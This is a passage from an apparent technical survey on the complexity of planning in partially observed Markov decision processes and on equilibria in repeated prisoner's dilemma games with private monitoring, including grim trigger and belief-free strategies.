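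With $m$ clauses and $u$ coin flips, a false statement may still give a POMDP worth $1-1/(m2^u)$, so this construction only shows that extremely precise answers are hard to get. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later constructions which show that finding the value within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard. The problem remains hard for simpler policies, since finding the best rule that reacts only to the latest signal is NP-hard.

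### Infinite horizons

Solving a partially observed Markov decision process exactly is undecidable when the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the decision maker has only probabilistic information about the state. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for both discounted and undiscounted total rewards in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

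The proof starts from a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with a probability above a given threshold. Nasu and Honda first proved this problem undecidable in 1969, and *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) includes a self-contained proof of about three pages. According to its sequel, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), results about matrix products, growth rates and probabilistic planning depend on this undecidability result.

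A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP without informative signals. The letters are the actions, and one extra action stops the process and gives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state. Since the decision maker learns nothing from the signals, a policy is a word, and its expected reward is the probability that the automaton accepts that word.

The undecidability comes from a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of binary strings, such as (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), the task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. In this example, the order first, third, second, third works because both sides give 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every list whether a solution exists.

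A POMDP can test a proposed solution by means of hidden bits. Start a bit at 0 or 1 with equal probability. For every digit $d$ in a string, leave the bit alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise set it to $d$. The probability that the bit is 1 then changes from $x$ to $(x+d)/2$ with each digit, and different strings always lead to different final values. Let $x$ be the final value for the joined first strings and $y$ the final value for the joined second strings. Before the process starts, chance selects one of three tests:

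- With probability 1/4, run two independent bits on the first strings and pay 1 unless both end at 1.
- With probability 1/4, do the same with the second strings.
- With probability 1/2, run one bit on each side and pay 1 only if both end at 1.

The expected reward is

$$\tfrac14(1-x^2)+\tfrac14(1-y^2)+\tfrac12xy=\tfrac12-\tfrac14(x-y)^2,$$

which reaches 1/2 only if the two strings are equal. Choosing the first pair alone gives $x=0.75$ and $y=0.6875$, for a reward of about 0.499. If the decision maker has to choose at least one pair before stopping, some policy earns 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a policy exists would therefore solve Post's problem. The emptiness problem, where the reward has to exceed the threshold, takes a little more work.

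### Exact and approximate answers under discounting

Discounting does not make the exact question any easier. Pay the blind decision maker $(1-\gamma)/2$ for each letter, and pay 1 at the end if the automaton accepts. If it accepts a word of $n$ letters with probability $p$, the word is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\right)+\gamma^n p=\frac12+\gamma^n\left(p-\frac12\right),$$

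which exceeds 1/2 exactly when $p$ does. Deciding whether the POMDP is worth more than 1/2 is therefore as hard as the emptiness problem.

The same formula shows why approximation is possible. A word of length $n$ can improve on 1/2 by at most $\gamma^n/2$, so an approximation can ignore all words beyond a length set by the allowed error. Similarly, by the error bound for value iteration, a long enough finite horizon gives an answer within any chosen error for every discounted POMDP. The exact question is undecidable because the answer may depend on arbitrarily small gains from arbitrarily long plans.

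An algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed eventually may still take far too long. In the tiger problem with $\gamma=0.95$, planning 238 steps ahead guarantees an error below 0.01, but there are about $10^{185}$ possible histories of that length. The problem is still easy, but only because few distinct beliefs arise in it.

Without discounting, late rewards count in full, so the argument for cutting off the horizon fails. One undiscounted problem is to find the highest probability of ever reaching a target state. No algorithm can tell in general whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even with a promise that one of the two is true, a result relayed in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Algorithms can, however, decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1, and they can approximate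 the highest probability of avoiding a bad state forever.

| Question | State visible (MDP) | State hidden (POMDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, exact | P-complete | PSPACE-complete if the horizon is at most the number of states |
| Infinite horizon with discounting, exact | P-complete | Undecidable |
| Infinite horizon with discounting, within a given error | Polynomial time | Solvable through a long finite horizon |
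| Highest probability of reaching a target, within 1/3 | Polynomial time | No algorithm |
| Long-run average reward, within a given error | Polynomial time | No algorithm |

Some undiscounted problems behave like discounted ones. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) describes a class of problems for blind decision makers in which an algorithm can approximate the long-run value to any accuracy, but the exact value is undecidable.

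### The curse of history and the curse of dimensionality

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of histories to search. With two actions and two signals, there are $4^h$ histories of length $h$, which is 1,048,576 for $h=10$ and about a trillion for $h=20$. This growth is called the curse of history, and it makes planning over full histories take time exponential in the horizon.

Using beliefs avoids this growth but introduces the curse of dimensionality, because the number of points in a belief grid of given fineness is exponential in the number of states.

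Which curse is worse depends on the problem. With two states, two actions, two signals and 20 steps, rounding beliefs to the nearest hundredth leaves 101 beliefs at each step, compared with about a trillion full histories. With 100 states, five steps and the same number of actions and signals, there are only 1,024 full histories, and any usable grid of beliefs is far larger. When the horizon and the number of states are both large, both methods take exponential time.

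*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) divides the known easier cases by which curse they avoid. In one group, the decision maker can only hold beliefs from a small part of the belief space. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) showed that approximate planning is efficient if every belief that can arise is close to some belief in a small set. An earlier result by Burago and colleagues (1996) covers problems in which each state always gives the same signal and no signal fits more than a few states. With 1,000 states and 500 signals that each fit two states, rounding probabilities to the nearest hundredth leaves about 50,000 beliefs, because each signal rules out all but two states.

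In the other group, old information stops mattering, so a short recent record is enough. Most results of this kind used to require the state itself to mix quickly under every policy, which a modeller can seldom guarantee.

### Signals that are always somewhat informative

Golowich and colleagues noticed that in the simpler hard examples from 1987, which show NP-hardness, the signals carry no information about the hidden state. They therefore put a condition on the signals and none on how the state moves. A designer often cannot change how a system behaves but can add or improve sensors.

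Write $O_b$ for the distribution of the next signal when the new state has distribution $b$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A POMDP is observable with constant $\kappa>0$ if

$$\|O_b-O_{b'}\|_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1\qquad\text{for all beliefs } b \text{ and } b'.$$

Beliefs that are far apart must predict clearly different signals. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets this condition with $\kappa=1/2$. Even for this simple sensor, nobody had previously found a provably good planning algorithm that avoids exponential time.

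The condition is useful because it makes a decision maker forget a wrong starting belief. Suppose two listeners in the tiger problem start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1 that the tiger is on the left, and both hear it there three times. Their beliefs become 0.85 and 0.39 after the first sound, 0.97 and 0.78 after the second, and 0.99 and 0.95 after the third. A single signal can widen the gap between two beliefs, as the first sound did here, from 0.40 to 0.46. But Golowich and colleagues prove that under observability the expected gap shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the policy.

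This leads to a simple algorithm. The decision maker keeps only the last $L$ actions and signals, pretends that every state was equally likely before them, and computes an approximate belief from that window. Working backwards over all possible windows, instead of all histories, gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The window has to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, and the running time is

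$$H\,(|\Omega|\,|A|)^{C\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $C$ is a constant and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For fixed $\kappa$ this is quasipolynomial, which means roughly $K^{\log K}$ for a problem of size $K$. With $K=1{,}000$ and logarithms to base 2, that is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^K$.

The theorem concerns growth rates and does not provide a practical solver. The detailed proof guarantees a reduction per step by a factor of $1-\kappa^4/2^{40}$, so with $\kappa=1/2$, a window that relies on it would cover more than ten trillion steps. Beliefs may converge far sooner, as they do for the two listeners, but the proof does not guarantee this.

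Planning can be hard even when any two states can be told apart. Golowich and colleagues construct a problem in which each clause of a formula corresponds to two states, and any two states in the problem give clearly different signals at a given step. But the signals of each pair are complementary, so a decision maker who considers both members of a pair equally likely sees the same uniform noise whatever the clause is. Planning in such problems takes exponential time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely used conjecture states that every algorithm for 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula whose clauses have three variables each.

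Observability requires at least as many signals as states, and Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best $\kappa$ for a given sensor is NP-hard. Some easy problems also fail the test. In the tiger problem, the sound after opening a door is pure noise, so $\kappa$ is zero, even though the decision maker needs only five beliefs.

### Decodability

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. Imagine someone who sees only the latest signal and has to guess the state, perhaps at random. A decoder is a rule $D(s\mid o)$ that gives the probability of guessing $s$ after signal $o$. Writing $O(o\mid s)$ for the probability of signal $o$ in state $s$, a POMDP is decodable with constant $\mu>0$ if at every step some decoder satisfies

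$$\sum_{o\in\Omega}O(o\mid s)\,D(s\mid o)\ \ge\ \mu\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

The guess is then right with probability at least $\mu$, whatever the true state. A linear program finds the best decoder in polynomial time.

The tiger problem passes this test once the state and the signal include the last action. After the agent listens, the decoder picks the side the sound came from and is right with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the decoder guesses at random and is right with probability 0.5, so $\mu=1/2$. Observability with constant $\kappa$ implies decodability with constant $\kappa^2/9$. The condition of Burago and colleagues, with at most $m$ states per signal, implies decodability with constant $1/m$.

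Every POMDP is decodable with constant $1/|S|$, since the decoder can pick a state at random. This does not contradict the hardness results, because $\mu$ appears in the exponent of the running time. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time at most

$$\text{poly(input size)}\cdot\left(\frac{C_1|A|\,|\Omega|\,|S|\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\mu},$$

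where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. For fixed $\mu$ this is quasipolynomial, but for $\mu=1/|S|$ it is exponential in the number of states.

The algorithm tracks when the state was last revealed. After each signal, the decision maker draws a guess from the decoder and adds it to the record. One can treat each guess as the result of a coin toss that the decision maker never sees. With probability $\mu/2$ the toss produces a reveal and the guess is certainly correct. Otherwise, the guess may be right or wrong.

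If the decision maker knew that the last reveal happened $q$ steps ago, nothing earlier would matter. The belief would follow from the guess made at that time and the actions, signals and guesses since then. Call this belief $\phi_q$. Since the time of the last reveal is unknown, the decision maker keeps a probability $w_q$ for each possible $q$, and the belief is the mixture

$$b=\sum_{q=0}^{L-1}w_q\,\phi_q.$$

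The probability of no reveal in $L$ steps is $(1-\mu/2)^L$, so a moderate $L$ makes longer gaps negligible. With $\mu=1/2$, a horizon of 100 and a permitted total error of 1, the formula in the proof gives $L=43$. (During the first $L$ steps the mixture has one more term, for the case in which no reveal has happened yet.)

Each $\phi_q$ depends only on the recent record, and the older history affects only the weights. The algorithm updates the weights by Bayes' rule at each step and rounds them to a grid. The grid has about $L$ dimensions instead of $|S|-1$, and $L$ grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The number of combinations of recent record and rounded weights is therefore quasipolynomial, and the algorithm works backwards through them as in an MDP.

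The weights in this method can carry information from the distant past indefinitely, whereas the method of Golowich and colleagues requires the decision maker to forget. But their older algorithm has a better running time on problems that satisfy observability when the horizon is long. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower condition, and Dobson and colleagues extended it to all decodable problems.

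### Why quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible

Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound, again by reduction from 3SAT. Their POMDP consists of many trials. Each trial has a randomly chosen clause, and the decision maker assigns values to all $n$ variables, about $\sqrt n$ of them per step, so a trial takes about $\sqrt n$ steps. The sensor reports the whole state, including the clause, with a fixed probability $\kappa$ and otherwise reports a random state. The reward is 1 if the decision maker satisfies the chosen clause in every trial.

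If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the decision maker can use it every time and earn 1. If none does, the decision maker needs to learn which clause chance has picked. In a small fraction of trials, about $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$, the sensor returns only noise, and any assignment then fails to satisfy the chosen clause with probability at least $1/m$. With enough trials, failure becomes likely and the value drops to 1/2 or less.

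The blocks and repeated trials bring the POMDP's size $K$ to about $2^{\sqrt n}$, up to a constant in the exponent, so $K^{\log K}$ is about $2^n$. An algorithm that found the value within 0.1 in much less time than $K^{\log K}$ would therefore solve 3SAT in less than exponential time, contrary to the hypothesis.

The bound also applies to decodable problems, as Dobson and colleagues note, because constant observability implies constant decodability. In this family the implication follows directly, since a decoder that takes the sensor's reading as the true state is right with probability at least $\kappa$ in every state.

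### States that become known

Two results from 2026 concern undiscounted infinite horizons, where no general approximation algorithm exists. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) studies problems in which every possible move has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. An example is a sensor that reports either the exact state or nothing. Unlike in decodable problems, the decision maker knows when the state has been revealed, but the probability of a reveal may be very small.

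For these revealing POMDPs, Asadi and colleagues approximate the long-run average reward in exponential time. Their algorithm tracks the set of possible states and ignores their probabilities. It looks for groups of these sets in which the decision maker can remain forever and can always get from any set to any other. Within such a group, the starting belief does not affect the best long-run average. Two decision makers who start with different beliefs can each wait for a reveal, and the second can then steer to the state revealed to the first and copy the first's policy from there. The steps before that do not affect the long-run average. The remaining task is to find the best way to reach a good group and stay there.

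They also prove that the problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, even if any fixed error below 1/2 is allowed. P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. In such a problem the number of possible states never increases, so a decision maker who knows the current state will also know every later one. The tiger problem belongs to this class if the game ends when a door opens, because the tiger stays put while the decision maker listens. The usual version does not, because the tiger moves at random after each opening and the decision maker doesn't see where it went. The class also includes any MDP with a finite list of candidate models and a prior over them, since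 the only hidden part is the correct model, which never changes.

For all these problems, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target to any accuracy. If the decision maker stays among the same sets of possible states for a long time, then either the signals eventually show, with any desired confidence, which group of indistinguishable states contains the true one, or only finitely many beliefs can arise. The algorithm can handle both cases. It always stops with a correct answer, but the theorem gives no bound on its running time.

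### What the belief state makes tractable

An agent can keep track of the past by updating its belief state, which takes about $|S|^2$ multiplications per step, however long the process has run. Estimating the state therefore takes polynomial time, even when choosing an action is PSPACE-hard. The belief state also turns planning into an MDP, which is tractable when a small set of beliefs, or of short descriptions that approximate them, covers the situations that matter. The practical solvers exploit this by concentrating on reachable beliefs.

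In the worst case, the optimal policy is hard even to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that optimal policies have no description of polynomial size unless PSPACE collapses to a class one level above NP, which few theorists expect. Under another standard assumption, Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result for nearly optimal policies and descriptions of quasipolynomial size. A decision maker can therefore have a short, exact summary of the past but no short rule for acting on it.

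Such rules do exist under observability or decodability with a fixed constant. For a problem of size $K$ and a fixed error, a decision maker needs to remember only on the order of $(\log K)^2$ bits during execution. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether fewer would be enough.

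## Facing a rival whose strategy is fixed

The easiest way to add a second player is to assume that the decision maker knows the rival's strategy and that the rival will not change it. The rival may still react to what it sees, but it follows known rules, just as a machine wears out faster under heavy use. Finding a best response is still a POMDP. The only change is that the hidden state must include whatever determines the rival's next action.

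### The rival's memory as part of the state

A strategy can depend on everything the rival has done and seen, so in general the hidden state must include the rival's whole history, which grows without limit. If the rival follows a finite automaton, also called a finite-state controller, the hidden state only needs to include the automaton's current node, which has finitely many possible values. Let $\Theta$ be the set of nodes, here called internal states, $f(\theta)$ the action in state $\theta$, and $T(\theta,o')$ the next internal state after the rival's signal $o'$. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) credits Mailath and Morris with the key observation that a player's own history then matters only for what it reveals about the rival's internal state, and that the set of possible internal states does not grow over time.

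Economists have studied this mostly in repeated games with private monitoring. The players repeat the same one-period game, and each privately sees a noisy signal of what the other did. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two store managers who set prices. Each knows how many customers came in, which depends partly on the other store's price, but not the price itself. A player's payoff depends only on their own action and signal, so it gives no further evidence of what the other player did.

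The world has no changing state of its own in these games, so the belief $b$ is a distribution over $\Theta$. After action $a$ and signal $o$ it becomes

$$b^{a,o}(\theta')=\frac{\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\sum_{o'\,:\,T(\theta,o')=\theta'}\Pr(o,o'\mid a,f(\theta))}{\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\Pr(o\mid a,f(\theta))}.$$

The inner sum covers the signals that move the rival from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The player's signal and the rival's new internal state both depend on the same pair of actions, and their errors may be correlated. Standard solvers require the signal to depend only on the action and the new state, so Iwasaki and colleagues define each state as a pair of the rival's previous and current internal states. A rival with two internal states gives four such pairs.

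The player's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so the best response is optimal among all strategies, including those that need unlimited memory. A player who is unsure which of several automata the rival follows can add the automaton's identity to the hidden state, just as the listener in the tiger problem added the quality of their hearing. Free information still cannot hurt the player, because a rival with a fixed strategy does not react to what the player learns.

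### A rival who never forgives

In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With the payoffs that Iwasaki and colleagues use:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 each | −1 for the player, 2 for the rival |
| Player defects | 2 for the player, −1 for the rival | 0 each |

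Suppose each player's signal of the other's action is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the other player's signal. The rival plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until it sees a signal of defection (a bad signal) and then defects forever. Its automaton has two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Let $b$ be the probability that the rival will cooperate in the coming period.

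At the start $b=1$. Suppose the player cooperates and gets a bad signal. The rival was certainly cooperating, so the signal must be an error. The rival switches to defecting only if its own signal is wrong, which has probability 0.1. The next belief is therefore 0.9, as it would be after a good signal.

If the player cooperates again, the second signal is informative, because the rival may already be punishing. After a good signal the next belief is

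$$\frac{0.9\times 0.9}{0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1}\times 0.9\approx 0.889,$$

where the last factor is again the chance that the rival reads the player's cooperation correctly. After a bad signal it is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}\times 0.9=0.45.$$

Whether 0.45 is low enough to stop cooperating depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.8$, defecting for ever against a rival who is still cooperating is worth $2/(1-0.08)\approx 2.17$, since the rival fails to notice each defection with probability 0.1. Following grim trigger is worth about 3.06 if the rival is still cooperating and −1.09 if it is already punishing. Averaging over the belief gives:

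| Situation, if the player has cooperated so far | Belief | Defect from now on | Cooperate and then follow grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2.17 | 3.06 |
| After any first signal | 0.9 | 1.96 | 2.65 |
| After a good second signal | 0.889 | 1.93 | 2.60 |
| After a bad second signal | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The two options are equally good at a belief of 0.55. The best response to grim trigger is therefore to cooperate twice, whatever the first signal, and follow grim trigger from then on. This is worth 3.12, compared with 3.06 for following grim trigger from the start, so grim trigger is not a best response to itself.

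Agreeing to ignore the first signal does not help the players. Both would then certainly cooperate in the second period, so each would know that a bad second signal was an error and would not want to act on it. Cooperation depends on the threat to punish bad signals, but a player who is sure that the other has cooperated has no reason to carry it out.

More patient players are even less inclined to punish. With $\gamma=0.9$ the break-even belief falls to 0.38, so a player should keep cooperating even at a belief of 0.45. Against a grim rival, a player who defects only after two bad signals in a row earns 4.22, while one who copies the rival's strategy earns 4.02.

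Bhaskar and Obara's *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (2000) shows that when the signals are independent, a pair of grim-trigger strategies cannot be an equilibrium for any payoffs or discount factor. After a long run of good signals, the belief that the rival is still cooperating settles at 0.8875, because each good signal leaves some doubt about whether the rival was already punishing. This is slightly below the 0.9 that follows a bad first signal, so a break-even belief high enough to justify punishing that first bad signal would also justify defecting after many good ones.

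Correlated errors can solve the problem. Suppose both signals are right with probability 0.9, both are wrong with probability 0.08, and each player's signal alone is wrong with probability 0.01. Each signal is right 91% of the time, hardly better than before. But a player who gets a bad first signal infers that the rival probably got one too, and the belief that the rival got a good signal falls to $0.01/0.09\approx 0.11$. This makes punishing worthwhile, and with $\gamma=0.9$ grim trigger is a best response to itself.

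For independent signals, Bhaskar and Obara let the players randomise once, at the start. In the example with $\gamma=0.8$, each player begins grim trigger with probability 0.55 and otherwise defects from the first period. A bad first signal is now evidence that the rival is a defector. It lowers the player's belief that the rival will cooperate from 0.55 to 0.11, while a good signal raises it to about 0.83, and in both cases the player wants to do what grim trigger prescribes. This is an equilibrium, but it gives each player a payoff of only 1.20, compared with 5 under permanent cooperation. Bhaskar and Obara prove that such equilibria can come close to full cooperation when errors are rare enough, provided that the players are very patient or can use a publicly visible random event to decide when to start afresh.

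### Checking an equilibrium with a POMDP solver

Because a best response to an automaton is a POMDP, a solver can test whether a pair of automata is an equilibrium. Kandori and Obara set out the idea in 2010, and Iwasaki and colleagues turned it into a program. For two players who use the same automaton $M$ in a symmetric game, it works as follows:

1. Assume that both players follow $M$ and find what it earns against itself, using the same kind of linear equations as for a single controller.
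2. Fix the rival at $M$, write the other player's problem as a POMDP, and compute the optimal value at the belief that the rival is certainly in its initial state.
3. Compare the two numbers. If they are equal, no strategy does better against $M$ than $M$ itself, and the pair is an equilibrium.

For grim trigger with independent signals and $\gamma=0.8$, the first step gives 3.06 and the second gives 3.12, so the test fails. If the two players used different automata, the same comparison would have to hold for each player.

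Rounding errors can make it hard to tell whether two values are equal, so the program also compares the optimal policy with $M$. The two need to match only in situations that can arise when both players follow $M$, since the solver's policy also covers beliefs that never occur. There may be several optimal policies, so the program starts the solver from $M$ to avoid missing a match. The solver may also fail to converge, because there may be no finite automaton that represents the optimal policy. In that case the program stops with a nearly optimal policy and, if that policy has the same value as $M$, runs a further check.

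Phelan and Skrzypacz test whether a player's automaton is optimal without solving the POMDP. For each internal state of the automaton, they compute the set of beliefs the player might hold in that state. The automaton is optimal if, at every such belief, the player cannot gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. The gain from such a departure is linear in the belief, so checking the extreme points of each set is enough. Grim trigger fails at one of these points. A player who has just seen a bad first signal is in the punishing state with a belief of 0.9. With $\gamma=0.8$, following the automaton is worth 1.96 at that belief, while cooperating once more before starting to punish is worth 2.21.

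Their method also shows whether a given automaton can be made to work by starting the game differently. The most favourable start puts the players in internal states they might have reached after playing for a long time, without telling them what happened. They applied the method to two firms that set prices secretly, and found that one-period price wars hold up better under private monitoring than two-period ones.

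### A search through 5,832 automata

A program that can check one automaton can check all the small ones. There are $2^3\times 3^6=5{,}832$ automata with three internal states, two actions and two signals, including those that effectively use fewer states. Iwasaki and colleagues tested every one in the prisoner's dilemma above with $\gamma=0.9$, varying the probability $p$ that both signals are right and the probability $q$ that a particular player's signal is the only wrong one. Only eleven automata, not counting duplicates, were equilibria over a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities.

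Grim trigger is among them, but a single error can end cooperation for good. It is worth 5.31 at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.01$, whereas permanent cooperation would be worth 10. The search also found a more forgiving strategy, which the paper calls two-period mutual punishment. A player defects after a bad signal and returns to cooperation after two bad signals in a row. This strategy is worth about 8.3 at the same $p$ and $q$. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2012), a short version of the same study, reports that it is the only one of the eleven that earns more than grim trigger.

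Forgiving a rival after two defections in a row lets the players return to cooperation together after a mistake. Suppose Ann mistakes Bob's cooperation for defection, and all later signals are right. In the next period Ann defects and Bob cooperates. Bob sees her defect and starts to defect too. Ann has not yet seen a defection since she began punishing, so she and Bob start counting defections in the same period. After both see two in a row, both return to cooperation. The mistake leads to one period in which only Ann defects and two in which both do.

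Tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the other player seemed to do last, handles the same mistake badly. Ann defects while Bob cooperates, then Bob defects while Ann cooperates, and they alternate until another error occurs. In the long run, they both cooperate in the same round only a quarter of the time. A player would do better to break this cycle by cooperating, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium with these signals.

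A strategy can also end punishment too easily. Under one-period mutual punishment, often called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, a single bad signal ends the punishment. With the payoffs above, someone who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 the next period, so defecting is worthwhile for anyone who discounts the future at all. This result depends on the payoffs. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2015), in *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?*, derive the exact condition for one-period punishment to be an equilibrium. If defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 2, with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.01$, one-period punishment is an equilibrium for any discount factor above about 0.755.

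Longer punishments make a strategy an equilibrium for a wider range of signals but lower its payoff. Three-period punishment is an equilibrium almost everywhere that two-period punishment is, but earns less. Even two-period punishment needs strongly correlated errors. When $q$ is close to zero, two-period punishment is an equilibrium for $p$ from 0.82 upwards. At $q=0.04$ the range shrinks to between 0.86 and 0.91, and at higher $q$ it disappears. Independent signals with an accuracy of 0.9 have $p=0.81$ and $q=0.09$, well outside the range.

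The ranking changes if the players nearly always receive the same signal, right or wrong. Tit-for-tat is then the most efficient equilibrium with at most three internal states, provided $q$ is below about 0.07, and the mutual-punishment strategies are no longer equilibria. A bad signal usually reaches both players at once, so under tit-for-tat they start punishing together and often stop together. The best way to forgive in this game therefore depends on how closely the two players' signals match.

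Iwasaki and colleagues also gave the players an extra signal about an event unrelated to the game. Usually, either both players see the event or both miss it. A lone decision maker would have no use for this signal, but two players can treat the event as a cue to forget the past and cooperate again. Grim trigger with this reset is still an equilibrium for some signal probabilities, and its average payoff is higher.

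### Equilibria in which beliefs do not matter

The other approach is to choose strategies for which no player needs a belief about the rival. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best response after every possible history of the other player. A player who secretly learned everything the rival had seen would still have no reason to change strategy.

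Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, considers the prisoner's dilemma above with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. A player looks only at the latest signal, cooperating if it is good and defecting with probability $\beta$ if it is bad.

From the other player's point of view, defecting now always gains 1. It also raises the chance of giving the rival a bad signal from $1-p_1$ to $p_1$, where $p_1$ is the accuracy of one signal. The rival's probability of defecting next period then goes up by $(2p_1-1)\beta$, and each defection by the rival costs the player 2. The gain and the loss cancel exactly when

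$$1=2\gamma\,(2p_1-1)\,\beta.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p_1=0.9$, this gives $\beta\approx 0.69$. The player is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period, whatever the rival has seen. Every plan has the same alpha-vector, so every policy is optimal and information about the rival cannot raise the player's expected payoff. The strategy just described is therefore optimal against itself, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

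This equilibrium works even with independent signals, under which grim trigger and two-period punishment fail. In the original payoffs, it gives an average of 0.86 per period, compared with 1 for full cooperation. Correlation between the players' errors makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the accuracy of each player's own signal.

The method fails if the players are too impatient or the signals too poor, because $\beta$ would have to exceed 1. At $\gamma=0.5$ it would be 1.25, so even certain defection is too weak a punishment. *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner’s Dilemma with Observation Errors* (Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2016) solves this by adding a third action, which gives the player who takes it the same payoff as cooperating but lowers the rival's payoff by $\alpha$. Nobody would choose it in a single round, since defecting gives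 a higher payoff. As a punishment in the repeated game, it supports full cooperation as the normal course of play whenever $\alpha$ is at least $1/[\gamma(1-3\varepsilon)]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of each of the two possible wrong signals. With an accuracy of 0.9 ($\varepsilon=0.05$) and $\gamma=0.5$, a penalty of about 2.35 is enough.

For general two-player games, Ely and colleagues show that the actions that are optimal in a given period do not depend on the history. They also show that automata with two internal states can produce every belief-free payoff if the players can coordinate on a public random signal. Patient players can reach a large set of payoffs this way. A folk theorem would cover every feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone, but in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma the belief-free set is smaller, even as the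 noise vanishes.

### Whether indifferent players would keep cooperating

In a belief-free equilibrium, the players cooperate, and punish with exactly the right probability, although they gain nothing by it. Heller (2017) argues in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that such behaviour would not last. He analyses what happens when a few members of a large population, who meet in pairs to play the repeated game, switch to a different strategy.

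Olszewski's example shows the difficulty. Suppose a small group always defects, with $\gamma=0.9$ and signals that are right with probability 0.9. The average payoffs per period, on the original scale, are:

| | Against the belief-free strategy | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-free strategy | 0.86 | −0.43 |
| Constant defection | 0.86 | 0 |

The defectors do as well as everyone else against the majority, because the majority's strategy gives every opponent the same payoff. Against other defectors, they do better than the majority does. They are therefore ahead in any mixture of the two types, and if successful strategies spread, cooperation disappears.

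Heller proves more generally that the only belief-free equilibria that can be evolutionarily stable are the trivial ones, in which the players repeat equilibria of the one-period game and ignore the past. Evolutionary stability may be too demanding a test, since even the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors can fail it, so Heller also proposes a much weaker one. An equilibrium fails the weaker test only if a sequence of small invasions can lead the population away from it to a strategy that is itself stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation fails even this weaker test, and so do the equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara.

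Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes to Bhaskar an older objection that also starts from indifference. Real players' payoffs presumably vary a little for private reasons. Such variations would break the ties, and it is not clear that the players would then still punish with the right probabilities. There is also some experimental evidence against the theory. The formula for $\beta$ implies that players should punish a bad signal less often when signals are more accurate, but Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people retaliated more severely.

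The best defence of belief-free equilibria is a result by Sugaya and Takahashi, which Heller discusses. They showed that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the probabilities of the signals. An equilibrium that relies on beliefs can break down if those probabilities differ slightly from what the players thought. Heller accepts this and concludes from the two results together that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection appears to be the only outcome robust both to small changes in the signal probabilities and to small groups of experimenters.

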